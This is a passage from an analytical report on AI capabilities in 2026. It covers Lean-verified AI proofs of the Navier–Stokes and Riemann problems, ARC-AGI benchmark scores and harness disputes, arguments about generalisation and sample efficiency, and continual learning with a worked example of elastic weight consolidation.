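Most of the later claims rely on Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, which human experts review.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, explains why having Lean code is not enough to show that a theorem has been proved, especially if an AI wrote the code. A reader has to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid.

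The post's example for the first question is Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural first attempt to write this in Lean uses the type for natural numbers, which in Lean includes zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement in the code is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. No one could prove this version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that makes a theorem easier than intended is more dangerous, because the proof will then succeed.

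### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal system, that blow-up is possible. The company published the proof both in writing and in Lean.

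The Clay Institute's formulation contains four statements, and a proof of any one settles the prize problem. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says its proof establishes statements C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Even if the proof is correct, whether a fluid can blow up without such a force would remain open.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

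Outside confirmation is weaker than a Lean proof might suggest. OpenAI did the formal verification itself. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled, but in December the institute still referred to "claims". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing a BBC report from that month, says humans had not yet verified the solution as confidently as the Riemann proof.

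How much of the idea came from the AI is also in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had worked for almost a year on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their approach to a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. OpenAI launched its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster had put his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and asked whether the company had trained the model on them. By his account, as Willison relays it, OpenAI did not answer that question but told him that the model did not look up user data.

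OpenAI released 722 further manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to the same internal model. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

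OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but outsiders cannot confirm how the model worked. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model.

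### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2, except those at the negative even integers. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean code.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. The statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so it is very unlikely that anyone tailored the wording to this proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves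 is exactly Mathlib's.

Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

Sutherland published a separate record of checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. His record also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider conjectures about other L-functions. The communities' certificate is for the original hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo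 repeated the checks and found no errors.

There is now very little room to doubt that the theorem is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' shared values, describes proofs as giving both certainty and understanding, but this proof has so far given mainly certainty. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute said it expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It had not decided on the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

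A proof checker cannot determine how much of the work Claude did. The communities' certificate credits Alpöge and does not describe the model's share, so the evidence is his own account. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and reports that he credits the model with one idea, the length of a chain of steps called theta lifts. He also admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, which makes it more believable that Claude supplied important parts. But he chose the direction of the work, the version of Claude is unreleased, and his employer went public that same week, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes. The best-supported reading is that an expert and a model together did something neither had managed alone.

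### "Earlier limits fell, so the remaining ones will"

Results like these invite a general argument about the abilities in the table:

1. Experts said that AI systems built by the present method could not do certain things.
2. Systems built by that method now do them.
3. The abilities still missing resemble the ones that have arrived, in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore the present method will supply the missing abilities too.

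The argument's opening premise is often false. It requires experts to have said in advance that the method could not do something, and why, but many had only reported current failures. For example, most of AISI's interviewees agreed that a lack of original scientific insight was a major shortcoming, but AISI had mainly chosen people who thought scaling might be enough. If larger models develop such insight, these experts will have been right about scaling.

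People can also easily credit the new systems with more than they have done. Hassabis wanted a system that could invent its own conjectures, not only prove existing ones. His examples were inventing the game of Go and arriving at relativity with the information Einstein had. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs do not meet this test, because people posed both problems. The proofs may well contain new ideas, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say that the Riemann proof does.

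Whether a claim about the limits of "the present method" is true also depends on what the method includes. The Navier–Stokes system consisted of thousands of agents exchanging messages, and Alpöge's project combined a model with an expert and a proof checker. If these count as the same method as a 2025 chatbot, anyone who said the method could never contribute to research mathematics was wrong. A sceptic can save the claim by counting each addition as a new method, but then the claim is little help in predicting the future, because developers can keep adding components.

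Selection bias weakens the argument further. Suppose experts name 20 missing abilities and AI systems acquire eight of them within five years. Someone who remembers only those eight sees a perfect record, though the true rate is 40%. The other 12 are probably harder on average, since the easier ones went first, so even 40% may be too optimistic for the next five years. Sceptics introduce the opposite bias if they drop each ability from the list once a machine has it, because the list will then contain only failures.

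In mathematics, we sometimes know how many problems a model attempted. OpenAI's model faced roughly 4,000 problems in the evaluation behind the October release, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the model answered about 9% of them. The true success rate may differ, because OpenAI chose what to publish and some of the answers may be wrong. In September, the company had also tried all six Millennium problems then open and announced a solution to one. These are extraordinary results for problems that had defeated specialists, but readers can't tell from the headlines how often the model failed.

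The most serious difficulty is the claim that the missing abilities resemble those models already have. Of all difficult work, formal proofs are about the easiest to check. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, of finding a correct proof and knowing it is correct. Without a checker, the user has 5,000 candidates, of which perhaps five are right, and no easy way to tell which. The checker can also grade attempts during reinforcement learning, which helps improve the model itself.

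Interia Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI* reports that two researchers, after 12 years of work, released a conventional 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis in parallel with Alpöge's. Specialists have to read such a proof line by line, whereas the Lean community certified 17 million lines in a day.

Much of the work in the table has no such checker. AISI points out that the results of a strategic decision may take years to appear and are then hard to trace to the decision, and that other work depends on taste. The present method may still work there, since language models already do much work that no program can check, and skills trained on mathematics may carry over to other fields. But the argument depends on an assumption about how far those skills carry over.

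Claude's failure on the Riemann hypothesis lasted only months, so it is a mistake to infer a permanent limit from a failed test. The record in mathematics gives much less reason to expect equally fast progress where answers can't be marked automatically. AISI suggests testing for such progress with competitions that need human judges, such as certain essay prizes. A run of wins there would be better evidence of it than another theorem.

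## Learning from few examples and coping with the unfamiliar

The models that produced the mathematical results of 2026 had trained on more mathematics than a person could read in a lifetime, so their proofs are weak evidence of how well models learn from few examples or handle problems unlike their training data. François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Ilya Sutskever disagree about much else in AI, but all three argue that models generalise worse than people.

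Their complaint covers two abilities. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of data, so the more sample-efficient of two learners needs fewer examples to reach a given error rate. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well a learner handles situations that differ in kind from those in its training data. Testers measure it by comparing the learner's error rate on new cases of a familiar kind with its error rate on cases of an unfamiliar kind.

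A learner can be sample-efficient without generalising well to unfamiliar cases, and vice versa. Suppose two programs learn addition from examples with two-digit numbers. One gets every two-digit sum right after 20 examples but fails when a number has three digits. The other needs a million examples but can then add numbers of any length.

In the late 1990s Marcus showed how small neural networks can fail on unfamiliar cases. He trained them to copy binary numbers but used only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them odd numbers, they still produced numbers ending in 0. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so training had pushed the weights towards always producing 0 there. Most people would have guessed that the rule was to copy the input. Both rules fit the examples perfectly, and a million more even numbers would not have shown which was right, so the rule a learner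 adopts depends on the kinds of rule it is built to favour.

### A child and a language model

A child hears on the order of 100 million words while growing up. Developers train a frontier model on ten trillion tokens or more, about 100,000 times as many. Tokens are a little shorter than words, but that hardly matters with numbers this rough. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 140,000 years to read the model's training text.

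The ratio somewhat overstates the difference. The model also learns dozens of languages, case law and organic chemistry from its text, and the child gets years of sight, touch and conversation that a word count leaves out.

People often reply that evolution did some of the child's learning, so pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together. This is a fair point, but whatever evolution passed on had to fit in the genome, however long its trial and error took. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at about four characters each, come to 40 terabytes, more than 50,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on a large stock of facts, but it could have passed on a very good way of learning.

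In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever accepted that evolution may explain why people see and move so well. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people probably have a better learning method than current models, and not just a head start from evolution.

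The other reply is that a trained model can learn a task from a few examples in its context window. If a user invents a rule, such as spelling each word backwards and adding its length, and shows the model three examples, the model can usually apply the rule to a fourth word without changing its weights. On this view, pretraining is a slow, expensive stage that happens once, and the fair comparison is between a person and a trained model facing the same new task.

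This is the better of the two replies, because a user cares more about how quickly a model picks up the next task than about how much text it was trained on. But the model loses what it picked up when the session ends, and a task that looks new to the user may closely resemble thousands of examples in the training data. Testing the reply properly requires tasks that the model cannot have seen and that ordinary people can do. Chollet designed ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to provide such tasks.

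### What an ARC-AGI puzzle asks

In the original version, released in November 2019, each puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids. The grids are at most 30 cells on a side and use ten colours. A hidden rule turns the left grid of every pair into the right one. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two attempts. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives some typical rules, such as completing a pattern, moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure. The rule changes with every puzzle, so practice on one helps little with the next. Solvers need no schooling, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

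Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) explain in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that most puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI took only one or two steps of reasoning, and that a program with enough computing power could find many of the answers by brute-force search. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle. One step may depend on the result of the step before, and the same symbol can mean different things in different places.

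ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives only a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions. It is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to act to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

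Claims that people score 100% on these tests mean that each task could be solved by at least some people. A New York University study cited by Vahdati and colleagues found that the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1. For version 2, the testers recruited more than 400 people, and ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, kept only tasks that at least two of them solved within two attempts. The average test-taker scored 60%.

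### Scores and costs on the static puzzles

Scores on version 1 stayed below 20% until 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The early figures in the table come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and eWeek. Those for December 2025 and February 2026 come from ARC Prize and Vahdati and colleagues.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
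| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75% | | $200 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, more computation | 88% | | Over $1,000 |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | Best competition entry | | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement program | | 54% | $30 |
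| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | $7.17 and $13.62 |

The price of a 75% score on version 1 fell about 400-fold in eleven months. Vahdati and colleagues found a similar fall between o3 and GPT-5.2 but attribute much of it to running fewer attempts in parallel. Poetiq's program proposes a solution, checks it against the example pairs, and revises it until it fits. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this method a refinement loop and describes it as the defining theme of 2025.

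By November 2026, models had little room left to improve on the two static versions. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2, far above the average person on both.

That made one of the main conclusions of Vahdati and colleagues' survey, which describes the field as of February 2026, out of date. They compared 82 approaches and found that scores dropped by a factor of two to three from version 1 to version 2 whatever the method. They took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization" (the ability to combine known rules in new ways). Claude Opus 4.6 was already an exception in their figures, scoring 93.0% on version 1 and 68.8% on version 2, a factor of only 1.35. They suspected that expensive computation was masking the weakness in frontier models, which was reasonable when a task cost $7 to $14. But GPT-6.2's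 scores on the two versions differ by less than three points.

### Games without instructions

An AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ten people played each game for the first time, and the second-best of them set the baseline. If the baseline player needed h actions for a level and the AI needed a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, capped at 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline player therefore scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

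People can also score low under this rule. Someone who takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best of ten players gets 44%.

No frontier model reached 1% at launch, and the squared penalty for extra actions explains little of this shortfall. ARC Prize planned to stop agents at five times as many actions as humans used. A level finished just inside that limit still earns 4%, so the best model, which scored 0.37%, could have finished at most about a tenth of the levels, weighted as in the score.

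ARC Prize investigated the reasons using the next pair of models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, and AI coding tools compared the models' written reasoning with it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the analysis covered 160 runs. One recurring error was false analogy, in which a model mistook an unfamiliar game for one it knew and played by the wrong rules. Marcus's networks failed in much the same way, by relying on what had always worked before.

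Scores then rose very quickly. All the figures below are for ARC Prize's standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In July, the commentator Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that anyone who extrapolated the trend would expect models to saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. Models saturated it in two months, though with a more generous harness.

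### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter. The games were the same, and neither harness contains hints about them. The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next.

With the standard harness, the model loses all its reasoning after each move except what it writes in its notes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and, when a game runs long, condenses the older material instead of dropping it. OpenAI offers both features to ordinary customers.

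The dispute over which is fair began in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for official results and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI reran the public games with the two features on and got 38.3%. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness must not be built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer if the tester reports them and the cost.

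Chollet's line is sensible, and it makes the 99.9% a legitimate result. The human players didn't have to forget their thoughts after every move, so testing with the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they had. The 62.7% instead measures how the model compares with other companies' models under identical conditions, and how well it copes when it must decide for itself what to remember. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should pass under those conditions too.

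The standard harness score also varies more across reasoning settings. With that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, the reverse of what one would expect. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Where it solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

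Many readers instead saw Astra's 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still remarkable.

Newer models have since caught up. ARC Prize's list of 22 November shows GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list has one score per model and doesn't name the harness, but these scores were probably achieved with the developers' own settings, because the 99.95% listed for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. If so, the 70.3% that Mowshowitz quoted for GPT-6.2 Astra with a different harness would be the standard score, up less than eight points since September.

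The list also shows that skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on version 1 and are two points apart on version 2. On version 3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%, though different settings may account for part of the gap.

### How efficiently the best model learns a game

With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline here was the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to beat than the second-best of ten. The result still means that Astra learned most levels from less experience than a typical successful player. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

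Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and in what order to act. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on screen.

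A few months earlier, people had to set up such a procedure for the models. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and plan with it. They report a score of about 99% on the public games, using Claude Opus 4.8 and, on the games where it did badly, Claude Fable 5. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the harness keeps the better of two runs for the games where Opus did badly. Even so, models that could do almost nothing on their own did very well once told how to approach an unknown game, and by September Astra worked that way without being told.

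Astra's learning is still expensive. ARC Prize paid human players about $13 per attempted game and $5 more for each one they completed. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the run covered at most 110 games and cost at least $171 per game.

### Were the games really unfamiliar?

Outsiders don't know what the leading models trained on, so they can't be sure that a game is new to a model even if ARC Prize has never published it. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that the company could have trained the model with reinforcement learning on similar games without seeing the real ones. Anthropic has not explained the model's improvement.

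The same article reports a useful check using Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. If Opus 5 had become generally better at unfamiliar games, it should have improved about as much on Witness as on ARC-AGI-3, where it had leapt ahead. But its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

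As Ning says, one would expect this pattern from training on a genre of games, but his test can't establish what Anthropic did. The results are also from July, before GPT-6 Astra.

In another test, ARC Prize, working with Duke University, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-crafted harness and ran it on one game the harness suited and one it did not. The model scored 97.1% on the familiar game and 0% on the unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had largely devised the strategy that failed to carry over, which is why Chollet excludes such harnesses from official scores.

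Researchers can remove the doubt about training data by training a small model from scratch. Vakde did this in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, using only about 1,000 puzzles. His model also trains on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, but not their test answers, so it adapts to each new rule by changing its weights. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it solved 44% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles but only 7% of version 2. Cognizant's researchers trained a 75-million-parameter model on ARC data, including altered copies of the examples. It solved about 76% of the same version 1 set and about 17% of version 2.

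These experiments show that a network can learn new rules from very few examples without training on internet text. Part of this efficiency comes from the two-dimensional layout of the grids, which the designers built into the models. Both models also lost more than three quarters of their score when the rules became more complicated, while the best frontier models now lose almost nothing. Broad pretraining may teach the frontier models something general about combining rules, or they may have trained on many more puzzles of this kind. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 competition winners, who scored 24%, needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples, so the second explanation can't be ruled out.

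### The argument that models generalise worse than people

Chollet puts the emphasis on learning efficiency, and Marcus on failure outside the training data. Sutskever compares today's models to a student who becomes an excellent competitive programmer after 10,000 hours of practice, and says he would expect a better career from a student who did well after 100. A version of the argument that combines their concerns runs as follows:

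1. A general intelligence has to learn new skills from little experience and cope with situations unlike those it trained on.
2. People do both well.
3. Models need far more data than people to reach the same skill.
4. Models lose far more of their skill than people do when a situation is unfamiliar.
5. More data and computing power make more situations familiar, but do not make models better at unfamiliar ones.
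6. Therefore the present method will not produce general intelligence without a new idea about learning.

Premise 1 follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence but not from every definition of AGI. A machine trained on every existing occupation could meet the HLMI standard until the occupations changed. Premise 2 is true, although the average person does less well than the slogan "humans score 100%" suggests, failing two in five of the version 2 puzzles.

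The 2026 scores do not refute premise 3 as it applies to training. Every model with a high score had been pretrained on an enormous amount of text, and the results do not show that developers can now use less. Within a single game, however, the premise is no longer true of the best models, since Astra needed fewer actions than a typical successful player.

The case for premise 4 has weakened the most. In March it was easy to defend, because people could finish games in which every frontier model was nearly helpless. That evidence no longer holds, so the premise now rests on the result on Witness and the narrowness of the games. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and lack the complexity of the real world. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are weak evidence that a model could cope with what a person faces in a new job, such as vague instructions, other people's moods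 and rules that nobody applies consistently.

The dispute is now mainly about premise 5. When ARC Prize launched version 2, it said the benchmark would draw attention to gaps that "scaling up" alone does not close. Models closed the gap on version 2 within about 16 months. Supporters of the premise can answer that this progress came from reasoning and reinforcement learning, which were new ideas. They can also say that each format simply became familiar. Scores fell almost to zero with each new version, even though models had just mastered, or nearly mastered, the previous one, which supports their view. But recovery has become faster, which counts against it. Recovery took about five years for version 1, well over a year for version 2 and less than six months for version 3.

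The falls in score are weaker evidence than they seem, because the designers build each version around what current models cannot do, which partly guarantees a low starting score. Better evidence would come from unfamiliar tasks chosen without looking at how models perform on them, and from models' first-day scores, before any developer has seen the format. If new models did about as well as people on such tasks, premises 4 and 5 would be very hard to defend.

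## Learning after deployment

GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than a typical successful player. But a person who plays one of those games on Monday is usually better at it on Tuesday, while Astra has to work out the rules again unless someone has saved its notes. Continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones, would remove this difference. GPT-5 scored zero on the closest equivalent in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

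Mathematically, a model's weights could keep changing after release. A developer could run a small training step after every conversation, using the customer's corrections as the signal. In practice, developers train in large batches before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) observes that agents trained by reinforcement learning also typically stop learning once they are in use, even where the reward signal keeps arriving, as when a ride-sharing platform records each completed ride.

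Developers have reason to keep the weights fixed, since new training can damage old abilities and undermines earlier testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is lost certification, not computing time. A released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and any outside sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights. Learning in deployment also puts privacy at risk. Millions of customers usually share the same weights, so information learned from one law firm's files could appear in answers to another firm.

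### What people use instead

Suppose an AI agent keeps the books for a building firm and notices that one supplier tends to bill twice for the same delivery. A human bookkeeper would remember this. The table shows what would happen to that knowledge under continual learning and its four main substitutes.

| Method | What changes | What happens to the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The model's input, for one session | It stays, word for word, until the session ends or the window fills |
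| Stored notes | A file outside the model | It comes back if the agent wrote it down and loads the note at the right time |
| Retrieval from a database | The model's input, filled by a search | It comes back if the database holds the old invoices and the search finds them |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, at the developer's site | It probably gets lost, because it matters to one customer among millions |
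| Continual learning | The weights or another lasting part of the system, during use | It shapes later work without a separate lookup |

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, counts any lasting change that affects later behaviour as continual learning, whether the change is in the weights or in another store the system can write to. By that standard, an agent with a notes file already learns continually. Most people who call continual learning a missing ability want more than that, so a claim of progress is hard to judge without knowing which part of the system could change. For example, AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* describes CL-Bench, a benchmark whose first version tested saved conversations, shortened histories, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that updates weights.

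Notes only help a model that uses them when they are relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test in which two models received an irrelevant note about an apple. Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. Newer models handle notes better, and the post predicts that notes and longer context windows will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

### Catastrophic forgetting with two weights

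A neural network spreads what it learns over many shared weights, so training on a new task changes weights that older skills depend on. Researchers call the resulting abrupt loss of earlier knowledge catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a well-known remedy, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show both the problem and the remedy.

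Suppose task A has the loss (w₁ − 1)², where a lower loss means better performance and zero is perfect. Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the weights start at (0, 0), w₁ rises to 1 and w₂ stays at 0 because task A's loss does not depend on it, so training ends at (1, 0).

Task B has the loss (w₁ + w₂)². At (1, 0) this loss is 1, and lowering either weight reduces it equally fast. Training therefore lowers both weights by the same amount until their sum is zero, at (0.5, −0.5). Task B is now solved, but task A's loss has risen from 0 to 0.25. The network could have solved both tasks, because (1, −1) gives a loss of zero on each. Training missed that solution because task B's loss contains no information about task A's use of w₁.

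Elastic weight consolidation adds this information. While training on task B, it minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here L_B is task B's loss, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. Fᵢ, an estimate of the Fisher information, measures how sharply the network's predictions on task A respond to a small change in weight i. In the example, F₁ can be set to 2, the curvature of task A's loss along w₁, and F₂ is 0. The total loss becomes

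(w₁ + w₂)² + λ(w₁ − 1)².

For any positive λ, this loss has a single minimum at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. During training, w₁ dips at first because task B pushes both weights down. The penalty then brings w₁ back towards 1 while w₂ keeps falling.

The method works on small problems. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated it on images of handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the pixels in a different way or rotated the images. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

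Large language models are harder to protect. The formula treats each weight separately, but weights often matter in combination. Suppose task A's loss were (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² instead. Training from zero would end at (0.5, 0.5), and both weights would look equally important. If task B's loss were (w₁ − 1)², the point (1, 0) would solve both tasks. But with λ = 1, the penalty holds w₂ at 0.5 and stops w₁ at 0.75, which leaves each task with a loss of 0.0625. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount would not harm task A, but a penalty on each weight separately doesn't allow for this.

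A network with billions of weights has far too many such combinations to store an importance value for every pair. Also, a language model's task A is everything it learned in pretraining, so many of its weights matter to something, and a penalty strong enough to protect them all leaves little room to learn anything new. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes the method as promising but says that several questions about its wider use remain unresolved.

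Developers can avoid much of the forgetting by mixing old training examples with the new ones. In the first example, training on both tasks together also leads to (1, −1). This is one reason periodic retraining works, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

### Four ways to write new knowledge into a network

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to limit which weights change or to improve the training data, with real but narrow results.

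**Weight updates at test time.** The TTT-E2E method trains a model on a long document while the model reads it. It updates some of the weights based on prediction errors, as in pretraining, so that they store information that would otherwise take up memory as context. Tandon and colleagues tested it on models with 3 billion weights. Predictions improved with longer documents about as much as a standard model's did, and the TTT-E2E model ran 2.7 times as fast as the standard one at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding an exact detail buried in a long text. The weights return to their starting values before each new document, so the experiment didn't test whether the model can retain what it learns.

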